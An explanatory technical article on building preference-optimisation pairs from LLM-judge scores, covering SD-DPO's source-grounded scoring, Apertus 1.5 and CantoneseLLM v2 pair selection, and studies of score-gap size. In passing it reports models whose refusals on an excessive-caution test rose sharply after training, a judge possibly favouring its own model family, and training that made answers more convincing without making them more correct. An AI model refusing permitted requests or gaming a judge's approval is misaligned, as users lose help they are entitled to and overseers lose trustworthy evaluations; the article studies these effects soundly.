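Yamamoto and Kawahara scored the same 26,291 preference pairs twice, once without the source text and once with it. The share of rejected responses that counted as wrong rose from about 11% to about 33%. The judge's instructions and the formula for the score also changed, so the source text may not account for the whole increase.

### Where the pairs came from

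The researchers wanted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to answer questions from memory about 265 articles, mostly long stories, from the reading-comprehension benchmark QuALITY. They first trained it on 449 million tokens of synthetic text describing how the people, places and things in each article were related. They then used preference optimisation to help the model retrieve what it had stored.

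gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote each question and its gold answer from the synthetic text. The gold answer was the chosen response and the base model's own answer the rejected one. (The base model here is the one that had already trained on the synthetic text.)

### Two scores for the same response

gpt-5-mini then acted as the judge and scored each rejected response from 0 to 1. For the pairwise factual agreement, or pFA, it read the question, the gold answer and the rejected response, and scored whether the two responses gave the same factual answer. For the context-grounded factual agreement, or cFA, it also read the article and scored the rejected response's accuracy against it. A grounding factor then multiplied that score:

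$$\text{pFA} = J(q, y_w, y_l), \qquad \text{cFA} = J(d, q, y_w, y_l)\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{v_l}{v_w}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score, $q$ is the question, $d$ is the document, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses. For each response, $v_w$ or $v_l$ is the share of its words that belong to a run of three or more words copied from the document. The factor lowers the score of a response that copies a smaller share of its wording than the gold answer does, and never raises a score.

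Suppose a story contains this sentence: "By January the lamp oil had run out and her brother had stopped answering her letters, and for both reasons Mara left the lighthouse." The question is why Mara left.

- Gold answer: "She left because her brother had stopped answering her letters."
- Rejected response: "Mara left because all the lamp oil had run out."

Without the story, the judge can only compare two different reasons and might give a pFA of 0.1. With the story, it can check that both are right and might give 0.9. Seven of the gold answer's ten words form a copied run, so $v_w = 0.7$. Six of the rejected response's ten words do, so $v_l = 0.6$. The grounding factor is 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86, and the cFA is 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.77. Yamamoto and Kawahara count a response as wrong if it scores below 0.5, so the rejected response is wrong by pFA but right by cFA.

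The factor can also lower the score of a correct answer. If the rejected response had been "She left because there was nothing to burn in the lamp", it would contain no copied run of three words, so $v_l$ and the cFA would both be 0, whatever score the judge gave it. Length also lowers the factor, because $v$ is a share of all the words. A response twice as long as the gold answer, with the same copied phrases, gets a factor of 0.5. In the multiple-choice pairs, the rejected responses averaged 135 words and the gold answers 61.

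The judge never scores the gold answer, so neither score is a score gap. If every gold answer deserved a 1, the gap would be 1 minus the score, but nobody tested whether they all do. Some may well be wrong, since gpt-5-mini wrote them from synthetic text and not from the articles.

### How the two scores are distributed

The paper's appendix compares the scores on the multiple-choice half of the data:

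| Score of the rejected response | pFA, without the document | cFA, with the document |
|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Middle (0.3 to 0.7) | 1.4% | 17.0% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 9.4% | 25.4% |
| Counted as wrong (below 0.5) | about 11% | about 33% |

Almost all the movement is downwards. About 36% of the pairs with a high pFA had a cFA below 0.7. These made up about 32% of all pairs, and the high band shrank by 31.6 percentage points, so at most about 1% of all pairs can have moved up into it. Cases like Mara's, in which the document raises the score of a different but supported reason, must therefore have been rare, although they were one of the researchers' main arguments for using the document. The figures better fit their other argument, that the document exposes errors in details the gold answer leaves out.

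The prompts also differ, so the document didn't necessarily expose errors in a fifth of the responses. The judge's instructions for pFA are to ignore format, length and level of detail. For cFA, they are to check whether the response uses the source's key terms and phrases, captures motives and nuances, and misses subtle details that the gold answer includes. A brief, correct answer could score 1.0 with pFA and 0.6 with cFA, even if the judge already knew the whole story.

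The grounding factor lowers some scores further, and the paper doesn't report the judge's scores before the factor is applied. The paper justifies the factor on the grounds that the judge is instructed to ignore differences in detail, but only the pFA prompt includes that instruction.

The judge may also have been given too little of the articles. Yamamoto and Kawahara cut off documents after 15,000 characters. The stories in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, also from QuALITY, were about 7,000 tokens long, or very roughly 28,000 characters. If that is typical, the judge often received only about the first half of a story, and a correct answer about the ending could look unsupported.

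### Why correct rejected responses do harm

cFA counted two thirds of the rejected responses as correct. One of them answers a question about how the last man on Earth reacts to the Chrysler Building in a ruined New York. Both responses in the pair reason briefly and pick option C, the right answer, and the rejected one has a cFA of 1.0. Standard DPO still lowers the rejected response's probability as strongly as if it were false.

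*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the loss pushes the rejected response down more strongly than it pushes the chosen response up, because the logarithm amplifies changes in small probabilities. Training on such pairs can therefore make the model stop giving correct answers that it gave before.

One remedy is to remove pairs whose rejected response is correct, as *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) does using the benchmark's annotations of correct actions. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead corrects preference labels that conflict with a yes-or-no factuality label, but there is no conflict when both responses are right. Even with those pairs removed, the gold answer in the remaining pairs still differs from the model's answer in length and phrasing, and DPO trains the model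 on that difference along with the facts.

### Deriving the inversion weight

Style-debiased DPO (SD-DPO) instead reverses the preference in these pairs so that differences in style cancel out. This requires choosing how much weight to give the reversed pairs.

Suppose that the DPO margin of pair $i$ is the sum of a factual part and a style part, and that the style part is the same for every pair:

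$$\Delta_i \approx \Delta_i^{\text{fact}} + \Delta^{\text{style}}$$

Before the first update every margin is 0, so every pair pushes its own margin with equal force. Of $N$ pairs, a share $p$ have a wrong rejected response and push the style part up. The other $N(1-p)$ are inverted, carry a weight $w$ and push it down. The two pushes cancel if

$$Np - wN(1-p) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

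If two of six pairs have a wrong rejected response, $w$ is (2/6) / (4/6) = 0.5. Standard DPO would learn six units of style and two of fact. SD-DPO would learn 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0 units of style and two of fact, because the four inverted pairs contain no factual difference.

The cancellation is exact only on average and only at the start of training. It also depends on whether the judge sorted the pairs correctly. On QuALITY, a $p$ of 0.33 from cFA gives a weight of about 0.5, while the 0.11 from pFA would give 0.12. Switching to pFA would also reverse the training direction for at least a fifth of the pairs.

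Inversion also has a drawback, since it lowers the probability of the gold answer, which is usually correct too. In early runs, it also made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Every gold answer ended in the same way, so lowering the probability of most of them made the model less likely to end its own answers. The researchers fixed most of this problem by leaving the end-of-text token out of the loss. They also added a penalty that keeps correct rejected responses from becoming less likely than they were at the start, but there is no such penalty for gold answers.

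Tie training, a related method by Moya and colleagues, uses pairs of equal quality with random labels. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) extends tie training by choosing which of these pairs to train on when the budget is limited. The random labels don't cancel the style difference in the other pairs, but the method doesn't require that difference to be the same in every pair. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not compare the two approaches experimentally.

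### Results on QuALITY

The test had 4,609 four-way multiple-choice questions, which the model answered without seeing the articles. The original Llama model scored 41.2%, and training on the synthetic text raised this to 56.2%. The table shows what preference optimisation added, with the same learning rate in every row. IPO and KTO are alternatives to the DPO loss, and SamPO corrects DPO for differences in length.

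| Training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.2% | |
| Standard DPO | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| Standard DPO, correct rejected responses removed by cFA | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| IPO | 55.7% | 46.0% |
| KTO | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| SamPO | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| SD-DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% |

Inverting the pairs did about 3 points better than removing them, at least at the best checkpoint. The paper highlights a different ablation, in which SD-DPO drops from 59.2% to 55.8% without the inversion, but that comparison also doubles the learning rate. At the higher rate, SD-DPO with the inversion scored 56.6%, so the inversion accounts for only 0.8 points there.

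The gain over the base model is less certain than it appears in the table. Over three random seeds, SD-DPO's best checkpoint averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. At the end of training, the average was 56.8%, 0.6 points above the base model, and one seed scored below the base model. The best checkpoints were selected on the same questions used for the comparison, which biases the results in favour of every trained model over the base model.

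Longer answers may explain part of the gain. The evaluation prompt asks for reasoning before the answer, but the base model mostly skipped the reasoning and averaged 28 words. After SD-DPO, responses averaged 200 words and typically retold the relevant part of the story before answering. Inversion favours the model's own long responses over the short gold answers, so it may have helped by getting the model to reason first again. But SamPO's answers shrank to two words, and its score still improved by 1.1 points.

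### What happened when pFA replaced cFA

No experiment tested SD-DPO with pFA on QuALITY. The two scores took each other's place only as filters for standard DPO, where they decided which pairs with correct rejected responses to remove. These are the best accuracies at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | No filter | pFA filter | cFA filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 52.8% | 56.5% | 55.3% |
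| 0.0000005 | 56.0% | 56.6% | 56.1% |
| 0.00000025 | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.2% |

pFA, the score computed without the document, did slightly better than cFA every time. This is only weak evidence for pFA, because the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds and the pFA filter kept only 11.7% of the pairs, compared with 33.6% for cFA. Less training did less damage in these experiments, so the smaller dataset may explain the advantage. Cutting the cFA set to the same size would have made the comparison fair. The paper shows that including the document changed the scores, but not that it improved training.

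### Results on AToKE

AToKE is a benchmark for facts that change over time. For example, Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976, and the model has to name the right club for the period in question. There is no long document behind these facts, so Yamamoto and Kawahara used pFA. They tested three base models:

| Base model | Wrong rejected responses | Accuracy before DPO | After standard DPO | After SD-DPO |
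|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 13.2% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 73.4% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Standard DPO did the most damage where most of the rejected responses were correct, as expected from the researchers' explanation. But correct rejected responses can't be the only problem. In the Gemma row, nearly three quarters of the rejected responses were wrong, and standard DPO still didn't help, while SD-DPO raised accuracy by 23 points. Differences of style probably matter even when the labels are mostly right.

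These effects are much larger than those on QuALITY, but they come from a single seed, and there was no run that only removed the pairs whose rejected responses were correct. gpt-5-mini both sorted the training pairs and marked the final answers. It accepted answers that contained the right fact and did not contradict it. After SD-DPO, 18% of the Llama model's answers were longer than 1,000 words, and most sentences in those answers were repeats.

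### What the earlier paper measured

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, had already paired gold answers with a model's own answers. They taught Llama 3.1 8B the contents of 128 Japanese entertainment news articles in repeated rounds. Each round had three stages: training on paraphrases of the articles, supervised fine-tuning on questions and gold answers, and standard DPO. After each stage, GPT-4.1-mini judged the model's answers to 100 questions, always with access to the article, and scored each answer either 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

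The paper reports no judge scores for the chosen responses and none with the article hidden, so we can't calculate the gap between chosen and rejected scores or compare scores with and without the source. It reports accuracy instead. The original model answered 2% of the questions correctly. In the first round, accuracy rose to 14% after the paraphrases, 38% after fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, and the model scored 54% on newly written questions. In the second round, with ten times as many training questions, accuracy on new questions reached 82%.

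The rejected responses were the fine-tuned model's answers to the training questions. The judge found 38% of a sample of such answers correct, so about 62% of the rejected responses were wrong, give or take 10 points, compared with 33% on QuALITY and 15% for the Llama model on AToKE. Standard DPO helped here. Accuracy on new questions after the first round was 54% with the DPO stage and 25% without it.

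### A clean two-by-two test

To find out how the source text affects the score gap, and whether training changes it, a developer needs the judge to score responses from the base model and the trained model, both with the source text and without it. In each of the four cases, the gap is the gold answer's score minus the score of the model's own response to the same question. The trained model has to generate new responses, because rescoring the old training pairs would not measure the effect of training.

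1. Choose questions that neither model trained on, each with a source text and a gold answer. Have a person check a sample of the gold answers.
2. Sample two responses to each question from each model and average their scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) samples the unmodified model twice in this way, which halves the contribution of its sampling noise.
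3. Have the judge score every response and every gold answer in a separate call, without saying which is which. The cFA prompt shows the gold answer beside the article, which can undo most of the article's benefit, as Kumar and colleagues found.
4. Score everything again with the source text in the prompt and nothing else changed. The instructions have to make sense in both conditions, for example "Score the factual accuracy of the response, using any material provided."
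5. As a control, score everything a third time with the source text of a different question. If this changes the gaps as much as the right text does, the judge is reacting to the presence of a document and not to its contents.

With 200 questions this takes 3,000 judge calls. The results might look like this, on a scale from 0 to 10 with invented numbers:

| | Gold answer | Base model | Trained model | Gap, base | Gap, trained |
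|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 8.4 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Source shown | 9.3 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

An LLM judge that scores without the source text rates the base model's answers almost as high as the gold answers, so training seems to have achieved little. Giving the judge the source reveals that many of the base model's answers are wrong, and that training closed more than half of the gap between the base model's scores and those of the gold answers.

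The gold answer's score cancels out when the two models are compared within one row. With the source, the gap narrows by 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 points, which equals the rise in the model's score, 7.8 − 5.3. Without the source, the rise is 0.4. The 2.1-point difference is how much of the improvement the judge missed because it didn't have the source. The gold scores are still needed to check whether the labels are right and whether the source made the judge harsher on everything.

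Other patterns call for different readings. All of these gaps are invented too:

| What happened | Base, hidden | Base, shown | Trained, hidden | Trained, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training taught the model facts | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Answers became more convincing but no more accurate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| The base model was already right | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The gold answers are wrong | 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
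| Training did damage | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

If the gap between chosen and rejected scores widens when the judge is given the source text, the model's answers usually contain errors that only the source reveals. A small gap without the source is poor evidence that two responses are equally good. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges scored responses one at a time without a reference answer. Chosen responses nearly always got high scores, often above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a 5-point scale, one 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored the chosen response strictly higher in just 50.1% of pairs.

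If training closes the gap only when the judge cannot see the source, the model has learned to write answers that look right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found this with a small Qwen model that judged its own answers to school mathematics problems without a reference. After DPO on those verdicts, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

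**The gap narrows when the judge sees the source.** Without the source, the judge had marked the model's answers down for something other than facts, such as their length or a reason that the gold answer doesn't mention. These are the pairs on which standard DPO trains the model away from correct knowledge. In the table, training then closes most of the gap scored without the source but doesn't change the gap scored with it, so the model has learned the style of the gold answers and no new facts. The gap could also have narrowed because the gold answers lost points, which should be checked before accepting this reading.

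**The gap reverses when the judge sees the source.** The judge now scores the rejected response above the chosen one, so the label is probably wrong. Training on such labels teaches the model to copy the errors in the gold answers, which moves the gap from −3.5 to −0.5 in the table and looks like progress. A reversal can also come from a faulty source, such as a document cut off before the relevant passage or an old article about a fact that has since changed. Reading 20 of the reversed pairs should show whether the labels or the sources are at fault.

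When the model writes both responses, a gap that shrinks over training can also mean that the rejected responses have improved along with the chosen ones. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a Llama model that repeatedly trained on pairs it had written and judged itself. When GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs as a fixed outside judge, the gap shrank ninefold over the rounds. The researchers argue that such similar pairs leave DPO little to learn from, so they took many of the rejected responses from the initial model instead. This restores the gap, though Pan and colleagues' findings suggest that the quality of the chosen responses may matter more.

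Small differences between the four cells may be noise. If the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 3 points across questions, the average over 200 questions has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The scale can also distort the comparison, because scores without the source tend to bunch near the top and have little room to rise.

The average gap can also stay the same while individual gaps change. For example, showing the judge the source might widen the gap by 3 points on half of the questions and narrow it by 3 points on the other half. The developer should therefore count how many gaps widen, narrow and reverse, and look at the questions in each group separately.

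## Turning judge scores into training pairs

The size of a score gap depends on what the judge can read and which two responses a developer pairs. Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of many responses gives the largest gaps, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether large gaps train better models.

### From candidates to pairs

Most pipelines follow the same steps:

1. Sample several candidate responses to each prompt, from the base model, from other models or from both.
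2. Score every candidate with the same judge, prompt and scale.
3. Apply a selection rule, such as taking the highest- and the lowest-scoring candidate, as Shi and colleagues did.
4. Drop the prompts on which the candidates tie or the gap is too small to trust.
5. Plot the gaps and the scores on each side, and read some of the pairs with the smallest and largest gaps.

As an invented example, suppose that the prompt asks why bread dough rises and that a judge scores four candidates from 0 to 9:

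| Candidate | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps as bubbles. | 9 |
| B | Yeast makes carbon dioxide and the dough traps it. | 8 |
| C | Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off oxygen, which the gluten traps as bubbles. | 6 |
| D | Bread is a staple food in many countries. | 1 |

The best-and-worst rule pairs A with D, whose scores differ by 8. That pair trains the model to answer the question instead of changing the subject, but the model almost certainly does that already. A second rule might require a chosen score of at least 8 and a gap of 2 or 3, then pick the pair with the highest chosen score. This rule pairs A with C, whose scores differ by 3. They differ only in the name of the gas, so the model can learn little from the pair except the correct fact.

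A looser rule that kept every pair with a score gap of at least 2 would produce five pairs from the four candidates. C would be the chosen response in one of them, so training would make the claim about oxygen more likely. Requiring a minimum score for the chosen response prevents this.

Choosing the responses with the highest and lowest scores also favours those with large scoring errors. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in Yagubyan's repeated scores. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest and lowest of four scores will differ by 1.2 points on average, and the highest and lowest of 24 by 2.3. A threshold that works for four candidates can therefore be too low for 24. Scoring the two selected responses again and applying the threshold to the new scores avoids this problem.

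### Apertus 1.5: a gap close to the maximum

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, built the models' preference data from the prompts in Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset by the OLMo team, and discarded its responses and labels. They also removed very long items and prompts that overlapped with their test sets, which left 245,898 prompts.

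Twenty-four models, with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, answered every prompt once. The judge, Qwen3-235B, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Each rating took a separate call, so the whole dataset needed about 25 million calls. The researchers averaged the four expected scores for each answer. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring answer became the rejected response.

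| | Mean | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 4.897 | 4.345 | 4.998 | 5.000 |
| Rejected response | 1.132 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 1.738 |
| Score gap | 3.766 | 2.804 | 3.974 | 4.000 |

The average gap of 3.766, out of a possible 4, mainly reflects how unequal the candidates were. On nearly every prompt, the judge rated at least one of the 24 models' responses almost perfect and another almost worthless. Twenty-four samples from a single model would probably have produced much smaller gaps with the same judge and prompts. The large gaps don't show that the judge can tell two good answers apart, because the pairs rarely contained two good answers. The gaps also vary too little to be useful for ranking the pairs.

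Three small models, EuroLLM-1.7B, Phi-4-mini and Ministral-3-3B, supplied 73% of the rejected responses. Phi-4-mini has about 4 billion parameters, but its average score was 1.82, lower than the 2.19 of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain its low score. All the models ran at temperature 1, but each kept its own default settings for excluding improbable words, so some may have produced more garbled text. A pair with one fluent answer and one garbled one would have a very large score gap but teach a capable model very little.

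The judge's scores may also be biased towards its own model family, Qwen. Half of the 24 models in the pool are Qwen models, and they supplied 76% of the chosen responses but only 14% of the rejected ones. The judge model itself wrote 21.6% of the chosen responses, compared with 16.2% for Qwen3.5-397B, which had a slightly higher average score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out self-preference. Even if the scores are unbiased, the chosen and rejected labels largely match whether a Qwen model wrote the response, so training may pass on Qwen's habits along with its better answers.

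Only the 70-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs. Its average across the development benchmarks rose from 54.0% to 56.1%, and its chat score doubled from 19.5% to 39.5%. Instruction following fell from 88.5% to 84.1%, and the average response grew from 253 to 501 tokens. (The researchers set $\beta$ to 25, which looks extreme beside the usual 0.03 to 0.1. Their version of the loss divides $\beta$ by the length of the response, so for 250 tokens it works out at 0.1.)

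Both models then went through online DPO, in which the model being trained writes new responses to each batch of prompts and a judge scores them immediately. The larger model wrote eight responses per prompt and the smaller one twelve, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses again formed the pair. To save time, a 27-billion-parameter judge scored only helpfulness.

Xu and colleagues tested that shortcut on a separate set of scored responses. Scores for different qualities can rise and fall together because some prompts are easy and some models are strong. To remove this effect, they subtracted the prompt's average and the model's average from each score and added back the overall average. The correlations between the four qualities fell from 0.75–0.85 to 0.64–0.75, which they considered high enough to use just one quality. The smaller judge also did at least as well as the larger one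 on three judging benchmarks.

Preference optimisation as a whole raised the larger model's benchmark average from 55.3% to 61.2% and the smaller one's from 49.3% to 54.8%. It also raised the refusal rate on a test of excessive caution, where some refusals are legitimate, from 25% to 68% for the larger model and from 8% to 79% for the smaller. The benchmark average doesn't include this test, and no one could have predicted the change from the distribution of score gaps.

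### CantoneseLLM v2: a threshold and a length rule

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used preference pairs in *CantoneseLLM v2* to fix empty reasoning sections. They wanted two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese before answering, but after supervised fine-tuning the smaller model left its reasoning section empty in 64.5% of responses and the larger one in 13.2%.

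Each model generated four candidates for each of 60,850 prompts, two from the ordinary prompt and two from a version that asked for an extremely detailed response. The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the ordinary version's answers higher more often, although the researchers had expected the detailed version to produce better ones. For the smaller model, the ordinary version won on 54% of prompts and the detailed version on 20%, with the rest tied. If the researchers had labelled the detailed version's answers as chosen and the ordinary version's as rejected, more labels would have contradicted the judge's scores than matched them.

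They instead ranked the candidates by a composite score:

| Component | Measured by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | judge | 3.0 |
| Completeness of the answer | judge | 3.0 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | judge | 2.0 |
| Whether the reasoning is in Cantonese | classifier | 2.0 |
| Length of the answer | logarithm of the character count | 1.5 |
| Length of the reasoning | logarithm of the character count | 0.8 |

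The candidate with the highest composite score became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring of the other three became the rejected one. A candidate couldn't be chosen if its reasoning was in another language, or if it had no reasoning and an overall score below 3. The chosen response also had to have a longer final answer than the rejected one. If the top candidate failed that test, the next-best eligible candidate replaced it. The two composite scores had to differ by at least 1.0. About one prompt in five produced a pair for the smaller model (12,204 pairs) and about one in four for the larger (14,679).

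The researchers rescaled the judge's scores from 1–5 to 0–1, so one extra point for overall quality adds only 0.75 to the composite, which is less than the threshold gap of 1.0. If the length terms use natural logarithms without rescaling, an answer twice as long gains 1.5 × 0.693 = 1.04, which is enough to pass the threshold with no difference in quality.

Under the length rule, the longer answer in every pair is the chosen response. Suppose a user asks for only the letter of the correct option. One candidate replies "B" and another explains at length why B is right. The first followed the instruction, but it can only be the rejected response, so the model may learn to ignore requests for brevity.

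That appears to be what happened. The models' main benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions, with an instruction to return only the letter. The models did so in 99% of answers before supervised fine-tuning, 70% after it and 10% after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score dropped from 89% to 77% because the scoring program looked for the letter at the start of each response, and 29 of the 84 responses didn't begin with one.

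Cheng and colleagues blame the way they selected pairs. This is plausible, but no comparison run isolates the length rule, and removing it might not have been enough. The composite score already rewarded length twice, and the judge's instructions reserved the top mark for completeness for "exhaustive" answers. The judge's input also included only the user's last message, not the system prompt. About 15% of the prompts had a system prompt, often with format instructions, and the judge couldn't check whether responses followed them.

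The pairs repaired the fault they were built for. The smaller model filled in its reasoning on all eight of the researchers' test prompts, and its benchmark average rose from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering about half of what it had lost in fine-tuning. But 88% of its pairs contrasted a response that had reasoning with one that had none. The model ranked 98.5% of held-out pairs correctly after a seventh of the training, and it learned little more from the rest of the run. Only 1.3% of the larger model's pairs had such an obvious difference, and its average rose by 2.3 points.

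To avoid the side effect, a developer can use a program to check whether responses follow format instructions and disqualify those that don't before scoring. Comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses also helps. If the chosen response is longer in nearly every pair, the model will probably learn to write more, whatever the judge was asked to reward.

### Does a larger gap train a better model?

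A gap can widen because the chosen response gets better or because the rejected one gets worse. Pan and colleagues separated these two changes. They gave every UltraFeedback prompt five responses of different quality, as scored by a reward model, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on different combinations:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
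| No preference training | | 12.7% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Compared with using the pair with the largest gap, making the rejected response much better lowers results by 2.9 points, while making the chosen response much worse lowers them by 10.7, although both changes shrink the gap. In another comparison, improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 points where the gap was small and 8.7 where it was large. A large gap therefore seems to help mainly because it tends to come with a good chosen response.

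Their theory gives a reason why very bad rejected responses may be wasted. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

A response becomes more likely if it is common among the chosen responses and rare among the rejected ones. To see what this implies, take $\beta = 1$ and suppose that there are only three kinds of response, with invented shares:

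| Kind of response | Starting model | Chosen | Rejected, mostly ordinary | Rejected, mostly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 70% | 19% | 80% | 10% |
| Broken | 10% | 1% | 10% | 80% |

With mostly ordinary rejected responses, the unscaled values for good, ordinary and broken responses are 0.2 × 0.8/0.1 = 1.6, 0.7 × 0.19/0.8 = 0.17 and 0.1 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.01, so 90% of the trained model's responses are good. With mostly broken rejected responses, the value for ordinary responses rises to 1.33 and only 55% of the trained model's responses are good. The second dataset has the larger average gap, but it mainly trains the model to avoid broken responses, which it seldom produced anyway. Real models generalise from one kind of response to another, so the effect in practice is surely weaker. In the experiment, training with the worst rejected responses gave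 the best results, by a small margin.

### Evidence for moderate gaps

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends moderate gaps. The researchers trained the same Tülu 3 model on responses from 17 models, which a judge scored from 0 to 9. They advise using pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 in which both responses score 8 or more. No pair can meet both conditions, since two scores of 8 or more on this scale differ by at most 1. A developer could apply the minimum to the chosen response only, as in the bread example. The researchers' rules for response pairs also include mixing the model's own responses with those of other models. They attribute 2.5 points of a total gain of 5.3 across six benchmarks to these rules.

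He and colleagues had five models answer each prompt and grouped the prompts by how much the scores varied. Training on the prompts with the least variation gave better results than training on those with the most, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. When the scores vary little, the gaps between chosen and rejected responses are small, so this result also suggests that larger gaps are not always better.

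The two groups may disagree less than it seems. Pan and colleagues measured gaps in a reward model's units, with averages from 1.3 to 4.5. Nobody has converted those into points on a judge's 0-to-9 scale, so a gap they call large may be one the other group would call moderate. The finding that pairs work better when both responses are good also seems to conflict with Yamamoto and Kawahara's practice of inverting pairs whose rejected answer is correct. On open-ended requests, one good answer can still be better than another, but two correct answers to a factual question may differ only in style.

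*AIR* also found that a single whole-number score per response trained better models than the average of five sampled scores, by 1.9 points, or the expected score, by 1.4. Yet the expected score usually makes the judge more accurate, and the Apertus team relied on it. Whole numbers may have worked better in *AIR* because they leave pairs tied when the judge is unsure, and the selection rule drops ties, while finer scores separate those pairs slightly, so they are kept and labelled. If so, an expected score with a sensible minimum gap between the two responses should do as well, but *AIR* didn't test that combination.

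### What else differs within the pair

Huang and Goyal argue that the gap should be judged against everything else that differs between the two responses. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin or DCRM, is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

The numerator grows with the gap between the reward model's scores, $r_w$ and $r_l$. In the denominator, $e$ is the number of tokens that would have to change to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-likelihoods under the starting model. A pair with a reward gap of 0.03, an $e$ of 200 and a $p$ of 40 has almost twice the DCRM of a pair with a larger gap of 0.04 but an $e$ of 500 and a $p$ of 100.

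Across datasets built in different ways, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. The researchers then used DCRM to choose pairs from an existing pool of five responses per prompt. When a small Llama 3.2 model trained on its own responses, its win rate was 24.8% with these pairs and 22.8% with the usual best-and-worst pairs, even though the DCRM pairs had a 15% smaller reward gap on average. For an older Llama 2 model, the win rate was 22.4% with either set of pairs.

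The gap still matters. When the researchers dropped it from the formula and picked the most similar responses, the Llama 2 model's win rate fell to 14.8%, barely above the 12.6% before training. Choosing nearly identical responses removes useful differences along with unwanted ones.

To see what the models had learned, Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between two responses. In pairs sampled from the Llama 2 model itself, 42% of the differences were improvements in something relevant, such as correctness, compared with 36% in pairs labelled by origin. They then used the same test to compare each model's answers before and after training. The figure was 30% for the model trained on the first kind of pair and 19% for the model trained on the second, so the gap grew from 6 percentage points in the data to 11 in the models.

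### Gaps in the starting model's probabilities

In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) use the term "preference clarity" for the absolute difference between a pair's two quality scores. To find clear pairs without paying for a judge, they divide each response's log-likelihood under the starting model by the response's length and keep a pair only if the two results differ by at least a threshold, in either direction. In UltraFeedback, the pairs that passed higher thresholds also had larger score gaps on average.

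A Llama 3 model trained on 31% of the pairs scored 7.80 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.40 when trained on all of them. The best result for Llama 3.1 was 7.88, against 7.74 with all the pairs, and for Mistral 7B it was 7.13 against 6.96. These gains are modest and come from one small benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers did not compare these results with training on a random subset of the same size, so some of the gain may come from using less data.

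This method favours the pairs that DCRM penalises. Diwan and colleagues keep pairs whose two responses have very different probabilities under the starting model, while Huang and Goyal found that models trained on datasets with larger differences tended to be worse, with a correlation of −0.55. Length may explain part of the conflict, because longer texts nearly always have lower likelihoods and only Diwan and colleagues correct for this. They also selected pairs within a single dataset, whereas Huang and Goyal compared datasets from different sources, where a large difference in probability often means that another model wrote one of the responses.

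### Can two weak responses make a good pair?

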